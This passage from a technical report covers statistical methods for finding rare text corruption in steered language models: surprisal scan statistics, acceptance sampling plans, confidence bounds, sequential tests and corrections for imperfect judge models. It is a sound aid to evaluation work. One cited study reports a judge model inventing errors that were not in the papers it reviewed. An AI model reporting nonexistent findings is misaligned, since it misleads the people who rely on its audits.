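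Averaging within a sentence can remove the advantage. In a 25-token sentence, the same 12 nats from one glaring token raise the average by 0.48, which is about one standard deviation (0.5) if the tokens are independent. Scoring each sentence by its most surprising token would probably work better for malformed words and stray characters. The p-value calculation stays the same as long as the baseline sentences are scored the same way.

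### Scan statistics for adjacent tokens

Higher criticism ignores the order of the scores. But corrupted tokens often come in bursts, so their position is useful evidence. A scan statistic uses position by sliding a window along the text, adding up the scores inside it, and recording the most extreme total. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) traces the method to work by Naus in 1965.

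Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that ten consecutive scores are each 2 too high. The total for the whole response rises by 20, which is 0.6 standard deviations because the total's standard deviation is √1,000. The total for the window containing just those ten tokens also rises by 20, but its standard deviation is √10, so the rise is 6.3 standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction for the 991 possible ten-token windows puts the 5% threshold at about 3.9 standard deviations, so the scan finds the burst easily.

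The window should roughly match the length of the fault. A window of 200 tokens would dilute the same burst to 1.4 standard deviations. Researchers can try several lengths if they correct for the extra tests. They need a separate scan for low surprisal to find loops.

*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) solves the related problem of locating the stretches of a document that carry a hidden watermark. Its method needs no fixed window and can find several stretches. The proof that it works for a single stretch assumes that scores in unmarked text behave like independent draws. Watermark scores are designed to do so, but the surprisals of neighbouring tokens are correlated. A safer way to set the threshold for corruption is to run the same scan on many outputs of the unmodified model and see how high the maximum score usually gets.

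A cumulative sum works in a similar way while the model is still writing. It keeps a running total of evidence, which falls when the text looks normal and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) used one to predict repeated statements in reasoning models, and its alarms came on average about 1,500 tokens before the repetition. It did not target repeated numbers, which many calculations legitimately contain.

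### How well the method found edits

Kashtan and Kipnis first tested their method by inserting human-written sentences at random places in machine-written articles on the same topics. The three datasets contained 9,821 Wikipedia introductions, 20,000 news articles and 10,000 scientific abstracts. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written the machine versions, and two smaller models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, computed the surprisal. The threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

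The method had "non-trivial power" in articles of only 50 sentences when 10% of the sentences were inserted. This is a low bar, since it means only that the method flagged such articles more often than the 5% expected by chance. Detection generally improved with longer articles and more insertions.

A second experiment used about 1,000 GPT-3.5 articles, averaging 180 sentences each, with sentences from real Wikipedia articles added. Higher criticism was more accurate than the smallest p-value in every setting tested, and it also beat a classifier trained on embeddings of whole articles. Accuracy varied significantly by topic, so a threshold set on one kind of prompt may not suit another.

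The third experiment is closest to a real inspection. A human editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in 18 short biographies by GPT-3.5. Each edited version scored higher than its original, but many did not reach the simulated 5% threshold.

| Scoring model | Edited articles flagged | Unedited articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

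With Phi-2, there were three false alarms in 18, when a 5% rate would give about one. The sample is too small to be sure the true rate is above 5%, but the result is a reason to follow the advice to calibrate on complete documents.

The Bonferroni correction flagged none of the edited articles, mainly because the baseline was too small. Most sentence lengths had only around 100 baseline sentences, so no p-value could fall much below 0.01, and multiplying it by the number of sentences in the text, 50 or more, gave about 0.5 or more. To reach the 5% level in a 50-sentence text, the smallest p-value must be 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 baseline sentences of each length. Pooling sentences of similar length would make that number easier to reach.

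The method did not work on sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, so Kashtan and Kipnis left them out. They also scored only the first 50 tokens of longer sentences. Applied unchanged to corrupted text, the method would skip "Take the вода." and most of a loop that has no full stops. It would also score the start of the loop as normal, because its p-values are low only when surprisal is high.

These experiments used no steered or edited models. The inserted sentences were fluent human writing, which differs only faintly from machine writing, and a malformed word should raise surprisal more than that difference does. But 10% of sentences is a high rate compared with the corruption considered here, and steering may change the surprisal of every sentence, corrupted or not, so it is unclear whether the method would do better or worse on steered text. Testing this would require running it on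 steered outputs in which human readers had already marked the corrupted sentences.

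## How many outputs must be inspected?

To rule out a defect rate of 0.1% at a 5% risk of error, an inspector must check 2,995 outputs and find no defects. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 outputs. These figures assume a detector that makes no mistakes and defects that occur independently across outputs. Later sections drop both assumptions.

### How acceptance sampling works

Factories use acceptance sampling to accept or reject a whole batch, or lot, after inspecting a random sample. A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains c or fewer defective items. For a modified model, the lot is everything the model would write for its users, so the sampled prompts need to resemble the ones users send.

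If a share p of the outputs is defective, then

probability of acceptance = sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. A perfect plan would have a curve that drops straight from 100% to 0% at the highest tolerable rate. Real curves slope, because a bad model sometimes gives a lucky sample and a good model an unlucky one, and a steeper slope requires more inspection.

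Inspectors usually design a plan around two points on the curve. As NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains, the producer wants a low chance of rejecting a lot at the acceptable quality level (the producer's risk), and the consumer wants a very low chance of accepting a lot at a worse rate, the limiting quality (the consumer's risk). NIST uses an older name for the limiting quality, lot tolerance percent defective. For a steered model, a wrong rejection means the developer loses a useful intervention, and a wrong acceptance means users receive corrupted text. Either decision is tolerable when the rate falls between the two levels.

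### Plans that tolerate no defects

The simplest plan has an acceptance number of zero. A model with defect rate p produces n sound outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below an accepted risk b, the inspector needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ b

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

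| Limiting quality | Outputs at 10% risk | Outputs at 5% risk | Outputs at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many outputs, but making the risk ten times smaller requires only twice as many. If a human reader spends 30 seconds on each output, the 5% column takes about 2.5, 25 and 250 hours. Most research teams cannot meet the standard in the last row unless they automate the inspection, but it is not excessive, because a product that generates a million answers a day with a defect rate of 0.01% still sends out 100 corrupted ones.

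### The cost of tolerating no defects

Zero-defect plans need the fewest outputs for a given limit, but they reject many good models. If the limit is 0.1% and the modified model's true defect rate is 0.01%, the model still has a 26% chance of producing at least one defective output in 2,995 and failing.

Allowing one or two defective outputs reduces this problem but requires a larger sample. The table compares three plans, each with the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk at 5% for a limit of 0.1%.

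| True defect rate | Accepted if 0 defective in 2,995 | Accepted if at most 1 in 4,742 | Accepted if at most 2 in 6,294 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

All three plans protect users about equally well at the limit, so the extra inspection mainly benefits the developer. To pass the zero-defect plan 95% of the time, a model can have at most one defective output in about 58,000. The maximum rate rises to one in 13,300 if the plan allows one defective output in the sample, and one in 7,700 if it allows two. If a developer expects a rate near 0.01% and can inspect 6,294 outputs, the plan that allows two seems by far the best choice. The zero-defect plan makes more sense when the developer expects essentially no corruption, or when the defects are critical, such as a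 garbled dose.

The inspector has to choose the plan before inspecting any outputs. Suppose an inspector checks 2,995 outputs, finds one defective, and then decides to continue to 4,742 and accept the model if no more turn up. A model with a defect rate of exactly 0.1% now has two chances to pass, so its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### From a count to an upper bound

A developer can report an upper bound on the defect rate instead of only accepting or rejecting the model, which lets readers apply their own limits. If a sample of n outputs contains no defects, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It follows from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If 3,000 outputs contain no defects, the bound is about 0.1%.

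The Clopper-Pearson bound covers every other count. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe it as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. For E defective outputs in n, it is the rate u at which a sample of n would contain E or fewer defective outputs with a probability of exactly 5%. For a sample of 2,995:

| Defective outputs found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
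|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.210% |

The 95% confidence level means that if inspectors used this method on many models, the upper bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The method also leads to the same decisions as the plans above, because a count is within the acceptance number exactly when its upper bound is within the limit.

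A bound applies only to the unit that the inspectors counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

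### What a clean evaluation can prove

Kaur applied this arithmetic to published safety evaluations, in which researchers send a model adversarial prompts and count harmful outputs. The calculation gives the probability that a model with a given fault rate produces no faulty outputs during an evaluation. It works for any rare fault, not just harmful outputs.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
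|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of 1% at 5% risk, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. Finding no harmful outputs on AdvBench supports an upper bound of 0.57% on their rate, or about one in 174. Kaur recommends that developers report that bound instead of saying they observed no harmful outputs. The same advice applies to steering papers, many of which test a few hundred outputs.

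Kaur also applies a harder test, which is how far a clean result should change an inspector's mind. A model with a 1% defect rate has a 5% chance of producing 299 clean outputs in a row, while a model with a 0.5% rate has a 22% chance. The clean result is therefore about 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate, which is useful evidence but much weaker than "95% confidence" may suggest. For a clean result to be ten times as likely at half a given defect rate as at the full rate, the inspector needs 458 outputs if the full rate is 1%, about 4,600 if it is 0.1% and about 46,000 if it is 0.01%.

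In the same comparison, a single failure can be stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is the stronger evidence, because the inspector would have expected several failures.

Small samples can also provide strong evidence. Kaur shows that if a procedure exposes 90% of bad models and falsely implicates 10% of good ones, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a corruption rate of 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody seems to have such a procedure for corruption. To show that one works, a researcher would have to test it on models known to be bad and models known to be good.

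### The chance of obtaining a certificate

Before an inspection, a developer can calculate the chance of passing it. Priye and colleagues did this for systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and must be certified to have a low error rate among the answers they give. The developer first finds the largest number of errors at which the upper bound still meets the limit, then calculates the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer at the system's expected true error rate. This probability is the height of the operating characteristic curve at that rate. Across 432 simulated cases, the predicted chance of passing differed from the simulated one by an average of 0.07 percentage points.

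The main example from Priye and colleagues has an error limit of 10%, a true error rate of 5% and a total risk of 5%. For an 80% chance of a certificate, a single group of answers needs 179 examples. If the developer wants a separate certificate for each of 50 groups, such as different tools or kinds of patient, each group needs 450 examples, because the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally among the groups. The margin between the true error rate and the limit matters far more than the number of groups. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 examples.

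Applied to corruption, with a limit of 0.1%, one group and the same 80% chance of passing, the calculation gives the following illustration.

| True defect rate | Outputs needed | Defective outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,742 | 1 |
| 0.05% | about 19,400 | 12 |
| 0.09% | about 590,000 | about 550 |

A model whose corruption rate barely meets the limit is almost impossible to certify. The developer would do better to reduce the steering strength, if that lowers the corruption rate enough, than to inspect more outputs.

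Dividing the risk also matters when researchers try several settings and keep one that passes. Suppose they test ten steering strengths, each with a defect rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reducing each setting's chance of passing to 0.5% brings the total back to 5%, but it raises the number of outputs that must be inspected without finding a defect from 2,995 to 5,296 per setting.

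### Certificates from 299 and 473 windows

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) provides a rare example of zero-defect certificates for a language model. Lee trained a small component to read events from the activations of an unchanged model, and a separate program combined the events exactly. The unit of inspection was a window of 262,140 tokens containing about 43,700 events, and a window passed only if the component read every event correctly. Each window had its own random seed and a separate run of the model, with nothing carried over, so it is reasonable to assume the windows are independent, even though errors within a window may be related.

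The target was a lower bound of at least 99%, at 95% confidence, on the probability that a new window passes. This requires 299 flawless windows. Three of the systems in Lee's main table met the target. One of them, built on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, was tested again on a new machine with 299 new windows. It passed 298, which lowered the bound to 98.4%, below the target. The failure came from a single misread among roughly 13 million events.

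Lee then planned a third test with 473 windows, the smallest number that allows one failure while keeping the lower bound on the pass rate above 99%. The system passed 472, which gives a lower bound of 99.001%. The run took 54 minutes on one graphics card and cost $0.63, so a large sample can be cheap when a program can compute the right answers.

The missed target is weak evidence that the system got worse on the new machine, because a system that fails one window in 1,000 would miss a target of zero defects in 299 windows 26% of the time. Lee was right to report the runs separately, since choosing another test after a failure gives a bad system an extra chance to pass. Still, the three runs together contain two failures in 1,071 windows, which would give a lower bound of about 99.4% if the total had been fixed in advance and the machines were equivalent.

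### Stopping early

An inspector who examines outputs one at a time can often stop before reaching a fixed sample size. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s. After each output it updates a ratio:

ratio = probability of the results so far at the bad rate / probability of the results so far at the good rate

Take a good rate of 0.01% and a bad rate of 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each defective output multiplies it by 0.001/0.0001, which is 10. Each sound output multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. The inspector accepts the model when the ratio falls to 1/20 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 20. These thresholds keep both risks at or below 5%. (Wald's usual thresholds for these risks, 1/19 and 19, are slightly looser approximations.)

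| Defective outputs so far | Reject if the latest one appears by output | Otherwise accept at output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,327 |
| 1 | – | 5,885 |
| 2 | 1,789 | 8,443 |
| 3 | 4,347 | 11,001 |

For example, if the only defective output in the first 5,885 is number 2,000, the inspector accepts the model at output 5,885. If the first two defective outputs are numbers 400 and 1,500, the inspector rejects the model at output 1,500.

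The sequential test should be compared with the fixed plan that allows two defective outputs in 6,294, which also keeps both risks below 5%. At the good rate, the sequential test needs about 4,200 outputs on average, a third fewer than the fixed plan. At the bad rate, it needs about 2,500. The average is highest when the true rate lies between the two, at about 5,500 outputs near 0.04%. A single run can go well beyond 6,294, so a practical plan also needs a maximum length and a rule for what to do when a run reaches it. For a model that produces no defects, the sequential test needs slightly more outputs than the zero-defect plan's 2,995.

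Sequential testing is most useful when each inspection is expensive, as with human readers. If a program can check 10,000 outputs overnight, stopping early saves little.

### Why the industrial tables do not fit a single model change

Inspectors in industry usually look up a sampling plan in published tables. The best known come from MIL-STD-105E, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled that standard in 1995, but its tables remain in ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003). According to NIST, the international standard ISO 2859 is based on an earlier version of the military standard.

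The tables assume a continuing series of lots. The current edition of part 1, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), specifies that the lots come from one producer using one production process. Much of the protection comes from rules that adjust inspection based on earlier results. In the 1989 version, inspectors move to a stricter plan after rejecting two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, and return to the normal plan after accepting five in a row. If they reject five lots under the stricter plan, they stop accepting lots by sampling until the supplier corrects the cause.

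Without the switching rules, a plan from the tables can provide weak protection. The smallest sample for an acceptable quality level of 0.1% is 125 items, none of which may be defective. Used once, this plan would pass a model with a 0.1% defect rate 88% of the time, as intended, but it would also pass a model with a 1% rate 28% of the time and one with a 1.8% rate 10% of the time. A developer who claimed that a model met "an acceptable quality level of 0.1%" because it passed once could easily mislead readers. The American Society for Quality warns that the level applies only with the switching rules and does not by itself describe the protection for an individual lot.

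A single model change is closer to an isolated lot. A new steering direction, layer or strength creates a new process, so there is no history of earlier lots to trigger a stricter plan. Part 2 of the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots and series too short for the switching rules. It organises its plans by limiting quality and usually keeps the consumer's risk below 10%. The plans calculated earlier in this section use the same approach with a 5% consumer's risk.

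The tables for a continuing series of lots could still be useful after release, because each day's outputs could count as one lot if the model stays unchanged. The tables would not suit very strict targets, because the Department of Defense restricts its plans to acceptable quality levels of 0.01% or higher and says they are unsuitable for rates measured in parts per million.

### The limit on showing very low failure rates

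Testing alone can't establish extremely low rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They assumed that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the tester starts with no information about that rate. After a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

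t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours, about 114,000 years.

Nearly the same formula applies to outputs. After 29,956 clean outputs, a tester with no other information should give even odds that the next 29,956 will also be clean. If a product writes a million answers a day, the chance that its first day is free of corruption would be only about 3%, so a zero-defect certificate at 0.01% does not come close to guaranteeing that users will see no corruption.

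Other evidence can raise confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it usually adds less than people hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and the tester again starts with no information, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful interventions, the expected chance that the eleventh succeeds would be 92%, but only if it is similar to the first ten.

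Engineers can test a bridge under heavier loads than it will carry, but Littlewood and Strigini note that software generally has no equivalent measure of stress. Steering strength might be a partial exception. If a model's outputs show no corruption at twice the intended strength, the model is probably safer at the intended strength. However, corruption sometimes sets in abruptly and differs between prompts, so a test at higher strength could support a certificate but not replace the sample at the intended strength.

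Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all software. The level of dependability that can be claimed depends on the system, the evidence and the tester's budget. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment judges results correctly. Testing language models raises a similar problem. A developer can generate a million outputs fairly cheaply, but at a defect rate of 0.01% only about 100 of them would be corrupted, and a detector that wrongly flagged one sound output in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

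## How do detector errors and the original model's own mistakes change the test?

The sampling plans in the previous section assume a detector that recognises every defect and never flags a sound output. Real detectors miss some defects, which makes a model look better than it is, and flag some sound outputs, which makes it look worse. When corruption is rare, false flags usually distort the test more, because nearly every output the detector checks is sound.

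### How detector errors change a sampling plan

If a share p of outputs is defective, then

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part comes from defects the detector catches, and the second from sound outputs it flags by mistake.

Suppose p is 0.1%, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.9%. A million outputs then include 1,000 defective ones, of which the detector flags 800, and 999,000 sound ones, of which it flags 999. So 56% of the flags are false.

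The zero-defect plan for a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 outputs without a flag. With this detector, a flawless model has only about a 5% chance of passing (0.999^2,995).

The simplest remedy is for a person to read every flagged output and discard the false flags. If the reader makes no mistakes, the test only has to allow for defects the detector misses. If the defect rate is at the 0.1% limit and the detector catches 80% of defects, the detector and reader together find defects in 0.08% of outputs. The zero-defect formula then gives a sample size of 3,744 outputs for the intended 5% risk. The reader has little extra work, because a flawless model produces about four flags in that sample and a model at the limit produces about seven. If the reader wrongly discards one real defect in ten, the sample size rises to 4,160.

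Asking the same judge model again is a poor substitute for a human reader. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on telling correct hardware code from faulty code and, for three of them, also took the majority of five verdicts on each item. All five verdicts agreed on 93 to 94% of items, and accuracy did not improve because the models kept making the same mistakes.

A plan that tolerates some flags can also work without a second reading, but it needs many more outputs. In the same illustration, inspecting about 14,200 outputs and accepting up to 17 flags keeps the consumer's risk at 5%, and a flawless model passes 81% of the time. This works only if the inspector knows the detector's specificity very precisely. If the specificity is actually 99.8%, a flawless model averages 28 flags and almost always fails.

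Inspectors who want an estimate of the defect rate, not just a verdict, can rearrange the flag-rate formula:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set labelled by people. (The paper's "sensitivity" is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, which is called specificity when the goal is to detect defects.) With the illustrative detector, 18 flags in 10,000 outputs give an estimate of 0.1%. If the specificity is really 99.85%, the same 18 flags give 0.04%.

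Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the detector's error rates. Suppose the inspector measured specificity on 10,000 sound outputs and sensitivity on 100 defective ones. Their variance formula then gives a 95% interval from zero to about 0.23% around the estimate of 0.1%. Almost none of that width comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity, so when defects are rare, extra labelling should go to sound outputs.

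The correction doesn't work when the detector carries no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the detector flags defective outputs hardly more often than sound ones. The correction also fails when there are no flags. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food orders, with an automatic gate meant to stop faulty conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks and didn't use the judge's quality scores.

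### Setting the alarm threshold

Many detectors produce a score, such as the highest surprisal in an output, and the inspector must choose the threshold score for raising a flag. The inspector first generates outputs from the unmodified model, using separate prompts that resemble the test prompts. Readers check the highest-scoring outputs and remove any that are corrupted, since these would push the threshold too high. The inspector then decides how many false flags to tolerate in the whole test and divides by the number of test outputs to get the allowed rate per output.

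For example, four false flags in 3,744 outputs is a rate of about 0.1% per output. With 20,000 held-out outputs, the threshold for that rate is the score that only 20 of them exceed. With 1,000, the threshold would depend on a single extreme output and could easily be far off.

If a person checks the flagged outputs, the detector can use a lower threshold and catch fainter defects. Being able to check 40 flags instead of four raises the tolerable rate of false flags to about 1%. If the lower threshold raised sensitivity from 80% to 95%, the plan would need 3,152 outputs instead of 3,744. Without this check, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of no false flags in 3,744 outputs can tolerate only about one false flag per 73,000 outputs, and measuring a rate that low takes several hundred thousand held-out outputs.

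The length of the whole test matters just as much when a detector scores individual tokens. Suppose an inspector sets the threshold so that a sound response of 1,000 tokens has a 5% chance of a false flag, or about one false alarm per 20,000 tokens. A test of 1,000 such responses contains a million tokens, so it would produce about 50 false alarms.

| Tokens in the test | False-alarm rate per token for a 5% chance of any false alarm | Threshold if scores are normally distributed |
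|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 20,000 | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 20 million | 5.3 standard deviations |

The last column assumes independent tokens and is too optimistic for real surprisal, which has a longer upper tail, so the threshold should come from held-out text. Recording only the highest score in each response and calibrating the threshold on those scores is easier, because it avoids estimating a rate of one in 20 million.

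Inspectors can also calibrate the verdict on the whole test. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this when testing whether a company selling access to a language model secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. The test counts the responses to which the advertised model assigns unusually low probability. To set a limit for that count, the researchers generated responses from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, including different temperatures and repetition penalties. For each setting, they simulated 2,000 honest tests and found the count that only 5% of them exceeded. They used the largest of these counts as the limit. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, slightly above the intended 5%.

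Using several settings is also useful when testing modified models, because a threshold based on one temperature and one set of prompts may raise false alarms when either changes. The intended effect of the intervention can also cause false alarms, so readers need to check specificity on the modified model's outputs too.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted defects

To measure a detector's sensitivity directly, an inspector needs many defective outputs, which are hard to collect when defects are rare. If 0.1% of outputs are defective, finding 100 defective ones takes about 100,000 outputs and a reader who misses nothing. Alternatively, the inspector can insert one known defect into each of a set of sound outputs, mix these with unaltered outputs, and count how many of the altered ones the detector flags.

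Sensitivity should be measured separately for each kind of defect on the defect sheet. Choo and colleagues, for example, report that their character rule misses practically no wrong-script characters, but the rule cannot find loops. An overall figure therefore depends on the mix of planted defects, which may differ from the mix the intervention causes.

Scoring the original of each altered output is also important. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose, in records of AI agents working with patient files. Six judge models scored the faulty and correct versions separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and flagged the faulty ones no more often. Looking only at the faulty records might have suggested that the judges caught more than half of the errors. When they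 saw the full record, including the data the agent had retrieved, they flagged only 6 to 8% of correct records and were far better at recognising faulty ones. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to check that the judges were not just reacting to altered text.

Any estimate from planted defects has sampling error. Suppose a detector catches 240 of 300 planted defects. The observed sensitivity is 80%, but at 97.5% confidence it could be as low as 75%. If the inspector uses the lower figure and assigns half of the 5% risk to this uncertainty and half to the sample of outputs, the plan grows from 3,744 outputs to about 4,900. Trying many detector settings and keeping the best one also biases the estimate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, address this for judges that screen out attacks. They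 write candidate prompts using one set of examples, calculate an upper bound on each prompt's miss rate using another, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates.

Planted defects can be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which AI code generators had written, but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). He suggests that this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that was generated to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that answers questions by querying a database. Its judge-based checks withheld 70 to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The 70 to 90% figure overstates how well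 the system detects planted errors, because it had already withheld a third or more of the same answers before the errors were added.

Models can also do better on real faults than on planted ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), models looked for the causes of failures in data-processing systems. GPT-5 named the right cause first in 70% of trials on real incidents and 43% on planted faults. One of the two smaller models also did better on the real incidents. There were only ten real incidents, nearly all of one kind, so the comparison mostly reflects different types of fault.

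In text, it is hard to predict whether real defects will be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. A model that generates a malformed word may continue with more broken text, which makes the defect easier to find, whereas a planted malformed word is followed by normal text. But a real malformed word may also be more plausible than one an inspector invents, which would make it harder to find. A developer can partly check this by collecting real defects at a higher steering strength and testing the detector on them too, although these defects may be more blatant than those at the intended strength.

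Planted defects also need checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers and had to replace the first set because the models found them too easily. Litvak made some of the harder errors by deleting text, including all seven that no system found. Six of Mahmud's original "buggy" designs turned out to work correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the test software. These six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

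### How often judge models miss small errors

Recent studies suggest that judge models often miss small local errors in prose. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In batches of up to seven papers, the model found six of 12 typos, such as "efficency", and nine of 12 absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". This was a small student project, and six out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 25% to 75%. With 48 papers in batches of eight, the model found only four of 144 planted errors and reported others that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model received the papers as links and may have failed to open some of them.

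Larger studies support the same conclusion, though none gives a miss rate for corruption. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports how closely four models agreed with professional annotators on different kinds of error. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Error | Two human annotators | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
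| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Character encoding | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.33 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

These categories are close to malformed words and wrong-script characters. The scores are low partly because even the human annotators rarely agreed. Still, the models did clearly worse than people on most of these errors, and only one model matched people on character encoding.

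*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found half of the errors in a set of English financial texts, and 57% of its flags were correct. Models had the most trouble finding errors in the middle of a document. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked 53 models whether single sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Linguists had chosen the sentences because they were hard for leading models, so the result exaggerates how often a judge would miss ordinary broken syntax.

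On code, judges made the opposite mistake. Eleven of the 12 models that Mahmud tested missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. At those rates, a test of 3,744 outputs would leave a human reader with about 70 to 2,200 false flags to check. Having three of the weaker models trace the logic step by step before giving a verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, but asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help.

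Sensitivity varies too much across the studies to give a standard figure for judge models, and several studies used models that are no longer the best available. Developers therefore have to measure it for their own judge, instructions and kind of output. The results support giving a judge one short output at a time, asking for its reasons before its verdict, and using simple rules for anything they can catch.

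### Separating added defects from the model's own mistakes

The unmodified model also produces some corrupted text, so the intervention may not have caused a given defect in the modified model's output. An absolute limit is used to check only whether users would see too many defects, whatever their cause. A test of added defects compares the two models to measure how much corruption the intervention causes.

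An absolute limit on the defect rate and a comparison with the unmodified model can give opposite results. If the unmodified model's defect rate is 0.2%, a harmless intervention will usually fail an absolute limit of 0.1%. If the unmodified model's rate is 0.001% and the intervention raises it to 0.05%, the modified model meets the limit despite a 50-fold increase. A developer needs the absolute limit to protect users and the comparison to find out whether an intervention adds corruption.

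The comparison takes many more outputs, because both rates are uncertain. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

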